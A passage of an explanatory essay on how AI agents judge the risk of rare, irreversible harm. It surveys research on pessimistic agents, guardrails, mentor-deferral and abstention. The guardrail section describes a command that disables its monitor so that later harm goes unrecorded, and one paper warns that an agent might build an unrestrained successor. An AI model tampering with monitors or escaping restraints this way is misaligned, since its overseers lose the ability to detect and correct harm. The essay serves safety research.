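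The samplers typically made only about 15 draws, divided between the two buttons. Across all six problems in the study, 78% of the samplers saw the rare result less often than its probability implied. When the rare result was bad, 92% of those who had seen it too rarely chose the option that could produce it, compared with 50% of the others.

Some researchers argued that small samples explained the whole gap between choices from experience and choices from description, but *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) disputed this. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) later analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. It found that small samples were the largest cause, but that a gap remained even when the samples matched the true odds. For events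 with a probability of 5% or less, the gap averages 13.3 percentage points, according to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021).

People also neglect rare harms that they have seen many times. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) had 250 students choose between pairs of doors over 360 trials and showed them the results of both doors each time. One door always lost 4 points, while another lost 40 points 10% of the time and nothing otherwise. In the second half of the experiment, the students chose the risky door 79% of the time, although both doors had the same average loss. Another group, for whom the rare bad result was merely winning nothing, chose the risky door 91% of the time, so students did give some extra attention to an extreme loss.

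The results fitted a model in which people judge an option by about three remembered outcomes and recall extreme outcomes slightly more easily. If people recalled three outcomes at random, someone judging the command with the 5% harm rate would recall no harm 86% of the time, however long the record.

Such habits also weaken the correction that lucky agents are supposed to get. *Confidence Freeze* (2026) reports experiments in which early success roughly doubled the odds that people would become locked into a choice. People with early success also responded less to later losing streaks, though that result was only just statistically significant.

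### Language models that learn from experience

A program can count every harm in its log, but an agent built on a language model might not. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared 110 people with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024. Each person or model played one of four games for 100 rounds. In one game, option A always gave 0 points, while B gained 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points per round. The players saw the results of both options after every round, so they could still learn about B when they avoided it.

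People chose B 71% of the time. The models chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how the researchers presented the earlier results. When the researchers reversed the signs, so that B usually lost 1 point but sometimes won 10, people chose it 28% of the time and the models chose it 14% to 49% of the time. People and models therefore both tended to neglect the rare result, whether it was good or bad.

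The models seem to have done so for a different reason. In the first game, 81% to 98% of their choices matched the rule of picking whichever option gave more points in the last round, compared with 67% of people's choices. After a loss of 10 points, the models mostly avoided B for one round and then went back to it. People's reaction was weakest three rounds after the loss and then grew again. An agent that follows the last-round rule will choose B about 90% of the time even if the rare loss is 10,000 points, because the last round was usually harmless.

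Some newer models still overreact to a single failure, especially when they write down lessons for later use. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 current models on 256 invented tasks, each with two tools. A log of at least 180 runs per tool showed clearly which was more reliable. Each model read about a run in which the more reliable tool had failed by chance and wrote a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then received the log, the result of that run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

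It picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. After a lucky success by the worse tool, the lesson made almost no difference. Bad luck therefore influenced the next choice much more than good luck did, as in the hot stove effect. An agent that switches tools after bad luck stops collecting data on the better one. The study covered only the next choice, so it doesn't show how long the mistake would last.

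Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool after 39% of the chance failures, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Some of the switching may have been reasonable, because the effect was about four times as large when the models weren't told in the log that failures were independent. In those cases, a recent failure could have been a sign of a continuing fault. Telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the overall rate to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that allowed the model to answer that nothing needed to change reduced it to 3.1%.

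### When harm would have ended the agent

Some harms would destroy both the agent and its record. Suppose 1,000 agents each run a command ten times, and any harm is fatal. About 599 agents survive if the harm rate is 5% per run, and about one survives if it is 50%. Every survivor has a clean record in both cases, so a survivor's record may seem uninformative about the harm rate.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, make this argument about human extinction. Suppose a huge volcanic eruption has a probability *P* of occurring in each period, and humanity has a probability *Q* of surviving it. If humanity has survived a given period, the probability that an eruption occurred in it is

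*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

With *P* = 50% and *Q* = 10%, this is 1/11, so the survivors' history contains 5.5 times fewer eruptions than the true rate implies. That factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in a historical record as evidence about events that would certainly have killed everyone. They therefore reject the argument that particle colliders must be safe because the Earth has survived more energetic cosmic rays for billions of years.

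If this argument is right, a maintenance agent should disregard its own clean record when it estimates the risk of a command that could destroy it. It would need evidence that doesn't depend on its survival, such as a log, kept elsewhere, of what happened to other agents. Astronomers similarly study exploding stars in other galaxies to learn how often such explosions happen.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence. An agent's chance of surviving ten runs depends heavily on how dangerous the command is, so surviving them is evidence about the danger. By contrast, a fishing net with six-inch holes catches no small fish, however many there are, so an empty net is no evidence of their number.

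Suppose humanity has survived 11 periods, with one eruption, and *Q* is known to be 10%. The table compares two possible values of *P*.

| Evidence | Probability if *P* = 1/2 | Probability if *P* = 1/11 | Which value it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| One eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

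Someone who takes survival for granted considers only the second row and concludes that eruptions are more common than they were in the record. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect because it leaves out the much stronger evidence in the first row. Together, the two rows favour the observed rate of 1/11 exactly as strongly as one head in 11 coin tosses would. The 10% chance of surviving the eruption makes no difference because it is the same for both values of *P*.

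Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth throughout and would have seen humanity die out if it had. The Martian and the human survivor know the same history, so Thomas argues that they should reach the same estimate. Thomas acknowledges that this argument depends on a disputed view about how to reason from facts about who one is. A monitoring program on another server could be in the Martian's position relative to a maintenance agent. It would be odd if the program could treat the agent's ten safe runs as evidence while the agent could not.

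I find Thomas's reply convincing for an agent reading its own complete history. Ten runs without harm are about 613 times as likely with a 5% harm rate as with a 50% one, whether or not harm is fatal. The usual upper bound of 26% on the harm rate therefore still applies, but a 26% risk of destruction is far too high for most purposes.

Survivorship can still mislead an agent that inherits someone else's log. Thomas compares a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet with one who picks ten young people on that diet at random and finds that they all live to 100. Only the second has good evidence for the diet. Suppose an engineer starts 1,000 agents, lets each run the command ten times, and gives a new agent the log of one that survived. The engineer is almost certain to have such a log if the harm rate is 5%, and still has a 62% chance of having one if the rate is 50%.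 The clean log is therefore only 1.6 times as likely under the lower rate, rather than the 613 times it would be if the engineer had picked the agent at random. To learn more, the new agent has to find out how many of the 1,000 did not survive.

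## Can an agent guard against every plausible account of the world?

A record of harmless runs may fit several accounts of what a command does. An agent can treat each account as a *world-model*, a hypothesis that gives the probability of every outcome of every action. Suppose command C repairs a damaged database, and three models fit everything the agent knows:

| World-model | What C does | Posterior weight | Harm probability of C |
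| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy | Repairs a copy, then swaps it in | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| Live | Repairs the live database | 0.08 | 1% |
| Overwrite | Restores an old backup over the live database | 0.02 | 90% |

The models agree about A and B, so the 310 harmless runs of those commands favour none of them. C's average harm probability is

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.08 × 1% + 0.02 × 90% = 1.97%

More than 90% of this figure comes from the overwrite model. If that model's weight were 10% instead of 2%, the average would be about 9%. The agent has little evidence about which weight is right.

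The agent could instead assume the worst plausible model, much as conservative Bayesian inference assumes the worst prior over a single harm probability. The exact weights then matter less, but the agent has to decide which models are plausible. C's worst-case probability of harm is 90% if the agent includes the overwrite model and 1% if it doesn't.

### Choosing the best worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that makes this choice with a single number, β. The agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of these models. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest.

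Suppose A fixes 80% of faults under every model, while C fixes the fault whenever it does no harm. If a fix scores 1 and anything else scores 0, A's expected score is 0.8 under every model. C's is 0.999 under the copy model, 0.99 under the live model and 0.1 under the overwrite model. With β at 95%, the agent considers only the copy and live models, so C's worst case is 0.99 and the agent runs it. With β at 99%, the agent considers all three models, so C's worst case falls to 0.1 and the agent runs A.

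This pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent sometimes lets a mentor choose. It defers when the mentor's policy might earn clearly more than the agent's own worst-case value, or when every policy's worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's results eventually become at least as good as the mentor's and that its chance of deferring to the mentor shrinks to zero, but they don't say how long either takes.

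### Why the agent respects precedent

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as the agent deleting a directory that has no backup. A program must be able to recognise the event from the agent's history and latest action, but the designers don't have to describe it or even think of it. If β is high enough, the agent probably won't cause the event unless the mentor has caused it first.

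The proof uses an imaginary world-model, the "doomed model", that matches the true one until the event happens, after which every reward is zero forever. Until the event happens, both models predict the same observations, so the data affect their weights equally, and the doomed model's weight remains a fixed fraction *c* of the true model's.

If β is high enough, the doomed model is always among those the agent considers, so any policy that would cause the event has a worst case of zero. The agent chooses another policy or, if every policy has a worst case of zero, asks the mentor.

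Misleading data could still reduce the weight of both models until the agent ignores them. But the chance that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/*k* of its starting value is at most 1/*k*, by a result closely related to Ville's theorem about the gambler. If *w* is the true model's prior weight, the probability that the agent respects the precedent throughout its lifetime is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*cw*)

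Suppose *w* is 1% and *c* is 1/1,000. A 99% guarantee then requires a β of 99.99999%. With β at 99%, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true model starts with more weight. If its weight rises to 50%, a β of 99.9995% is enough for the same guarantee.

Running C for the first time is an unprecedented event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never run C unless the mentor does so first. Like the penalty for little-tried actions in offline learning, the doomed model applies simply because C is new, even without evidence that C is dangerous.

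The theorem also covers only the final step towards an event. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns more. Whatever the value of β, the agent learns to favour heads, so an observer will eventually become 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. This would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. At a high β, the mentor will probably make the choice that takes the observer to 99%, but the agent's earlier choices will have brought the observer close to that point. In the same way, the theorem doesn't rule out an agent nearly filling a disk, so that the mentor's next routine save crashes the server.

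### A guardrail for another agent's actions

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar reasoning to a *guardrail*, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks any that seem too dangerous. They compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. A majority vote can overrule the correct member, but the committee's highest harm estimate is never lower than the correct member's. The guardrail therefore uses the highest estimate from any theory that is plausible enough.

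Their bound for independent data multiplies each model's weight by its harm probability and uses the harm probability of the model with the highest product. For C, the products are 0.0009 for the copy model, 0.0008 for the live model and 0.018 for the overwrite model, so the estimate is the overwrite model's harm probability, 90%. With enough data, the true model has the highest weight. Another model can then have a higher product only if its harm probability is also higher, so the guardrail doesn't underestimate the danger.

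The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough. It also applies only if the models predict different data, so it doesn't apply to C while the agent has data only on A and B.

An agent's data are rarely independent, because its earlier results affect what it does next. When data aren't independent, the guardrail keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and every more likely one. The copy model's share of this combined weight is 100%, the live model's is 8.2% and the overwrite model's is 2%.

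| α | Models the guardrail keeps | Highest harm probability for C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Copy | 0.1% |
| 5% | Copy and live | 1% |
| 1% | All three | 90% |

Suppose the designer accepts a probability δ that the guarantee fails. If α is below δ times the true model's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail keeps the true model at every step, and the guardrail's estimate is never below the true harm probability. For example, if the overwrite model is true and has a prior weight of 2%, an α below 0.1% gives a 95% guarantee. The designer doesn't know which model is true, so they have to assume a minimum for its prior weight.

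### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit problem with ten arms. Each arm has a random set of up to ten features, which the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updates their probabilities after each reward.

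If a reward exceeds a certain threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about the expected average reward of the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The researchers chose this design to represent conflicts between profit and safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps and tried several values for the maximum probability of harm that the guardrail would allow. An episode also ended if the guardrail blocked every arm.

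| How the guardrail estimates harm | Result |
| --- | --- |
| True probability, which a real guardrail wouldn't know | Almost no explosions with a low limit, many with a limit of 10% |
| Average over all models | No explosions with a low limit, frequent explosions with a higher one |
| Worst case, α near 1 | Rarely blocked an arm, frequent explosions |
| Worst case, middling α | Broadly similar to the average |
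| Worst case, α near 0 | Blocked almost everything, few explosions and little reward |
| Model with the highest product | About as cautious as α near 0 |

Even perfect knowledge of the risk didn't help when the limit was too high, since a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

Because each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000, and the guardrail blocked almost every arm at settings near zero. At higher values of α, its estimates of harm were high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer arms. It usually underestimated the danger of arms with a true harm probability of 50%.

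The average did about as well as the worst case with a middling α, but it had the advantage of starting weights that were exactly right, because the hidden list came from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. A maintenance agent has no assurance that 2% is the right weight for the overwrite model.

### Too cautious and too slow

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. Some simple models may fit any amount of data and still rate harmless actions as dangerous. Nobody has shown how much this would hamper an agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

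Caution can also leave the agent without a safe option. Suppose the agent adds a plausible model in which leaving the fault alone has a 90% chance of destroying the database. Running C and doing nothing then have the same worst case, even if the agent thinks one is far more likely to end badly.

The amount of computation is a further obstacle. If a server has 30 relevant yes-or-no facts, they can combine in more than a billion ways, and each combination could be a separate model. Before every action, the guardrail would have to weigh these models and search for the most dangerous plausible one. Bengio and colleagues expect finding the plausible set to be much harder than approximating the posterior, and suggest training neural networks to do much of this work in advance. Cohen and Hutter say their own agent is tractable only with a very simple set of models.

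### Making harm expensive instead

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get similar caution from an agent that averages over its models. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is a large number. Once the agent has learned to expect rewards between 0 and 1, it has little to gain and a great deal to lose from trying anything new.

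Suppose *L* is 1,000, and harm from C would mean a reward of −1,000 at every later step. C has an average harm probability of 1.97%, so its expected value is about −19 and the agent prefers A. If even the best policy has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over. The mentor also takes over at random times so that the agent can learn from the mentor's actions. These random takeovers become rarer over time.

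Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, when acting on its own judgement, this agent never causes an event before a mentor has, provided that *L* is at least

2^(*K* + constant)

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise the event. Unlike the bound for the 2020 agent, this condition doesn't depend on the prior weight of the true model. But each extra bit in the event's description doubles the *L* required, so protection against complicated events requires an enormous *L*.

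A single precedent may not be enough to remove the protection. The agent can cause the event for the *n*th time only if

*n* × (log₂(*n* + 1))² > *L* / 2^(*K* + constant)

If the right-hand side is 1,000, mentors have to cause the event 36 times before the agent can cause it on its own judgement. This seems sensible for a command such as C, because one harmless run by a mentor is weak evidence that C is safe.

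The paper also proves a limit on how far the agent can fall short of its best mentor over any number of steps, whereas Cohen and Hutter proved only that the agent eventually catches up. But the limit grows at least as fast as the square of *L*. When *L* is 1,000, the limit exceeds the worst possible shortfall until the agent has made more than 10²⁰ decisions. The agent may learn much faster than that, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

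No computer can run the ideal agent exactly, and the agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without the same restraints, and that a mentor who takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

### When no model is true

Cohen and Hutter's theorem and the guardrail bounds assume that the agent gives the true model some prior weight. Bengio and colleagues use a coin example to show what can happen when it doesn't. Suppose a command does harm in half its runs, but the agent considers only harm probabilities of 10% and 90%, and weights them equally at the start. Each harmless run multiplies the odds in favour of 10% by nine, and each harmful run divides them by nine. The odds never settle, so the agent keeps moving between near-certainty in one wrong model and near-certainty in the other.

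After 100 runs, there is a 38% chance that harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by at least four. In that case, the agent favours the 10% model over the 90% model by at least 6,561 to 1. A guardrail with α set to 0.1% then drops the 90% model and puts the risk at 10%, even though as many as 48 of the 100 runs may have done harm.

A designer can reduce this danger by including more models, but no list is likely to describe a real server completely. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a decision theory for agents whose models are incomplete in this way. An agent can put several models in a set without weighting them, and judge each action by its worst result across the set. If the lowest and highest chances of harm in the set are 10% and 90% for the next run of the command, the set also covers every probability in between, including the true 50%. It would not cover a true probability of 95%.

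Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind. In a test where the agent had no good grounds for assigning probabilities, it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents. The agent handles only problems in which actions don't change the state of the world, so it couldn't yet plan a series of repairs.

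### When harm goes into the log as harmless

A guardrail can also learn the wrong meaning of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare two models that differ only in whether the harm column in the log shows that harm occurred or that the monitoring system recorded it. While the monitor works, both models predict the same log, so their relative weights stay the same.

Suppose a command then wipes a database and disables the monitor, so the monitor records no harm. If the model based on real harm gave that record a 1% chance and the model based on recorded harm gave it 100%, the odds shift towards the recorded-harm model by a factor of 100. After two such failures, the factor is 10,000. The guardrail may then drop the correct model and approve any action whose harm the monitor won't record.

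With a low enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both models until the first such failure. If the correct model also counts tampering with the monitor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. It protects much less well against a monitor that breaks by accident.

### Replacing the list of models with a trained predictor

Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, which is developing a system called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed the system, which would estimate how likely events are without having goals of its own. LawZero expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for other AI agents.

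Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe such a guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. A neural network learns to approximate the posterior average, so its ideal answer for C is about 2%, not 90%. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the agent acts with the odds if it holds back, and blocks the action if the increase is too large. If holding back carries a 0.1% risk, running C multiplies the odds of harm by about 20. If leaving the fault alone carries a 10% risk, as in an earlier example, C passes easily. The paper says that cases where holding back is risky need a separate analysis.

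Its main theorem limits the chance that training produces a predictor that systematically underestimates harm. The researchers argue that such predictors are rare among those with similar overall accuracy, because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They also argue that training won't favour them if it never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. For example, suppose at most one in a million untrained predictors at any level of accuracy is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times as common at that level. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most 1 in 10,000. The theorem assumes both numbers, and the researchers argue that they should be small but provide no measurements.

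This guarantee is relative to the risks the posterior can predict. If the overwrite model is true, an honest estimate of 2% is badly wrong, and the paper explicitly excludes harm from honest mistakes. Small increases in risk may also add up over many approved actions, so the paper requires a separate check on the whole series.

A trained predictor also makes errors that an exact Bayesian calculation would not. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that a low average error in training can hide large errors in rare worlds and after rarely tried actions. If the true model has a prior weight of 2% and the agent takes an action 100 times as often as the training data did, the upper limit on its prediction error can be 5,000 times the limit in training. Suwandi proves that the actual error can also grow in this way, though not always. If nothing the agent has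 seen distinguishes the true model from the others, the true model's low weight makes no difference and only the factor of 100 remains.

The same problem affects attempts to build a practical version of Golden Handcuffs. Suwandi gives an example in which an approximate agent hands over to a mentor at the right times but is less successful than the ideal agent at avoiding an event.

For C, the factor of 100 becomes infinite because the training data contain no runs of C. The network can then predict anything about C without increasing its training error. If its prediction is too favourable, an agent that uses the network to plan will be biased towards C.

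## When a mistake cannot be undone, what do asking for help and abstaining add?

An agent that can't trust its predictions about command C could ask someone who knows the server or leave the server alone. Average regret is a poor measure of how much either option helps, because it can shrink to zero even if the agent destroys the only copy of a database.

Plaut and colleagues instead use the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, which is the product of the chances at each step. With a constant risk of 0.1% per step, that chance is 90% over 100 steps but about 0.005% over 10,000.

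A shrinking risk may not be enough either, as the earlier example of the steadily more careful agent showed. The table shows the chance of avoiding catastrophe for an agent that knows it will take *T* steps and adjusts its risk per step to that number.

| Risk per step | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/√*T* | 0.003% | almost zero | almost zero |
| 1/*T* | 37% | 37% | 37% |
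| 1/*T*^1.5 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

The average risk per step goes to zero in every row, but the total risk goes to zero only in the last. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all steps minus the agent's, and they require it to go to zero as *T* grows. A guarantee for the geometric mean of the per-step chances, which other researchers had proved, is too weak. With a 1% risk on each of 10,000 steps, the geometric mean is still 99%, even though a catastrophe is almost certain.

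### Learning from a mentor's answers

On each step of the model, the agent sees the situation, such as how full the disk is and which services are running. It then either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step. The agent never sees this payoff, so it learns only from the mentor's answers, not from its own harmless runs.

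To use an answer more than once, the agent needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. If the agent applies the mentor's answer from one situation in another, the risk differs from that of the mentor's own choice there by at most

*L* × distance between the two situations

Suppose the mentor ran A when the disk was 80% full, and *L* is 0.1% per percentage point of disk use. Running A at 82% then adds at most 0.2% to the risk. This bound is based on the distance between situations, unlike the earlier similarity bounds, which were based on the distance between commands.

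### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Even with this assumption, the agent may need to keep asking for help forever. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks to zero as *T* grows, then in some cases its chance of catastrophe approaches 100%, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

In their proof, each situation is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose we divide this range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two commands has no risk, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. A separate coin toss for each section decides which command is safe, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

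An agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions gets information on at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it picks the wrong command on about 45% of all steps, and each wrong command carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. These risks add up to about 11, which leaves the agent roughly a 1 in 80,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. It would do no better if it knew *L* and every future situation in advance.

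### When the agent can learn the mentor's rule

That example works because the mentor's rule has 10,000 unrelated parts. If the agent knows that the mentor follows one of only 1,024 rules, it can do what most of the remaining rules recommend and discard the ones that the mentor's answers contradict. Each mistake that the mentor corrects eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the agent makes at most ten mistakes.

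The *Littlestone dimension* of a class of rules is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. Plaut and colleagues prove that if this number is finite and the agent knows the class, both its regret and the rate at which it asks for help can go to zero.

They prove the same for some classes of rules with a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of situations in which the rules can produce every combination of answers. The rules "run A if the disk is less than *x*% full, otherwise run B" have a VC dimension of 1, because no *x* gives B for an emptier disk and A for a fuller one. An adversary can still force endless mistakes by choosing situations ever closer to *x*, so the theorem for such classes also assumes that no narrow range of situations is too likely.

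The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent lists a finite number of rules that approximate the class and gives them equal weight.
2. On a small share of steps, chosen at random, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every rule that would have answered differently.
3. On the other steps, it picks a rule at random according to the weights and looks up the action that this rule recommends.
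4. It searches its record for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If there is none, or the distance is too large, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the answer to the record.
5. Otherwise, it takes the recommended action.

The random questions limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's choice, and the similarity check limits the risk each departure adds. If the agent departs 50 times in a million steps and each departure adds a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, the total added risk is at most 0.5%. With only the similarity check, the agent could make a million such departures, and without that check a single departure could be fatal.

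The similarity check also keeps the agent from running C on its own until the mentor has run it in a similar situation. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent waits for a precedent too, but unlike this agent, it needs a prior over world-models. Either agent may never learn how dangerous C is. A mentor who always picks A may consider C dangerous or simply unnecessary, and the agent can't tell which from the answer "A".

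If *n* numbers describe each situation, regret falls roughly in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)), and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls roughly in proportion to *T*^(−1/(4*n*+2)). The total risk is lower for longer runs because an agent that expects a longer run requires closer similarity from the start.

### Getting work done in a world without resets

This guarantee covers only catastrophe, not how many faults the agent fixes. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended it to cover reward in Markov decision processes where some changes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) presents a method for such environments that needs no mentor but requires a map of the states each action can lead to.

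Plaut and colleagues compare the agent and the mentor in separate runs from the same starting point. If the agent wipes the server on its first step and the mentor doesn't, the agent's regret includes every later repair it can no longer make.

They split this regret into two parts: the agent may choose worse actions in the states it reaches, and it may reach worse states. To limit the second part, they use the fact that the agent never sees payoffs. Its behaviour can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, so the earlier guarantee holds simultaneously for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. One such definition counts ending up in states that the mentor would have avoided.

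The shortfall in reward is then at most *T* + 1 times the guaranteed limit on added risk. If that limit is 1% over 10,000 steps, the agent loses at most about 100 points out of a possible 10,000.

In the new theorem, both the average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help fall roughly in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)). The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to reduce the share to 10% |
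| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

The agent needs answers from all over the space of situations. If ten numbers describe each situation, halving the permitted distance multiplies the number of regions to cover by 1,024, and describing a server would take far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but they expect that an initial set of recorded data would greatly reduce the number of questions. The maintenance agent's 310 runs could help if a trusted engineer had chosen those commands.

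### Abstaining when nobody can help

Liaw and Plaut consider an agent without a mentor. In each round, it sees the situation and either *commits* to following an existing routine or *abstains*. Abstaining is always worth 0, and the agent learns nothing from it. Committing is worth at most 1 but can lose any amount. The routine is worthwhile in the most familiar situation, and its value changes by at most *L* per unit of distance from there.

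A single careless commitment can cause an infinite expected loss. Suppose the routine is worth 1 minus the distance, and the distance is 2 half the time, 4 a quarter of the time, 8 an eighth of the time and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected distance, which is therefore infinite. An agent that always commits in its first round then has infinite expected regret, although half the time it loses only one point.

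Liaw and Plaut prove this for every distribution with an infinite average distance. The theorem applies to standard bandit algorithms such as UCB1, because they start by trying every action. Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds before that doesn't help. Real losses are never infinite, but the example shows that rare, very unfamiliar situations can dominate an average.

Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that average regret goes to zero if every situation is very unfamiliar, as in their example described earlier.

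For less extreme cases, one proposed algorithm always abstains outside a *trusted region* around familiar conditions. It divides this region into small boxes and keeps an average of the results in each. Inside the region it is optimistic, committing unless the box's average is still below zero after adding one margin for noise and another for differences within the box.

If the region has a radius of ln *T*, expected regret is at most a constant times

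(*L* + σ²) × *T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)) × (ln *T*)^(*n*+1) + *T* × (share of situations outside the region)

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term is mainly the cost of testing the boxes, and the second is the benefit the agent may miss by abstaining outside the region. For any fixed distribution of situations, average regret goes to zero, but very slowly. Over a million rounds, the algorithm uses about 2,800 boxes if one number describes a situation, 600,000 if two do and 44 million if three do. Even with one number and the constants set to 1, the first term is about 1.9 million, while an agent that always abstained would lose at most a million.

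The algorithm did much better than this in simulations with one number and up to 500,000 rounds. Liaw and Plaut compared it with an optimistic algorithm in four settings, and both did well in three. In the fourth, where very unfamiliar situations were common and the routine worked badly in them, the cautious algorithm still did well but the optimistic one did terribly.

The radius is 6.9 for 1,000 rounds and 13.8 for a million, because a longer run gives the agent more time to make up for a loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable whatever the length of the run, so the model is a poor fit for a command that might destroy the only copy of something. When such a loss is possible, a longer run should make the agent more careful, as it does in the algorithm with a mentor. The agent also has no way to start using C in this model, since it knows of no situation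 where running C is worthwhile.

### When the mentor is busy and waiting is dangerous

The guarantees for asking for help are relative to the mentor, so if the mentor has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent that matches the mentor has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent.

The mentor must also be available. The theorems limit the total number of questions in a run, but not how many arrive at once. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights while about 1,000 of Waymo's robotaxis were operating in the city. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for remote confirmation. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created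 a backlog, and the delays added to congestion.

If each of 1,000 cars asks one question an hour, and each answer takes a minute, 17 people can keep up. If all the cars ask at once, the same 17 people need about an hour to answer them all. Copies of an agent are likely to find the same events unfamiliar, so their questions will tend to arrive together, often during an emergency that also keeps the mentors busy.

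Many of the cars stopped at intersections, and tow truck operators spent hours removing them, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Axios warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or during a fire. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that officials and Waymo later agreed that they relied too much on first responders to move disabled cars. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, uses the incident to argue for a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue its trip.

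Stopping in traffic can therefore cause harm, as can leaving a server fault unfixed, so neither is the harmless option that Liaw and Plaut's model assumes.

### Does the agent notice that it needs help?

Both algorithms need a reliable measure of familiarity, but things that look alike can differ greatly in danger, as the two `rm` commands did. Plaut and colleagues assume in their theorem that the agent measures distances perfectly, and they describe detecting unfamiliar situations as a major open problem.

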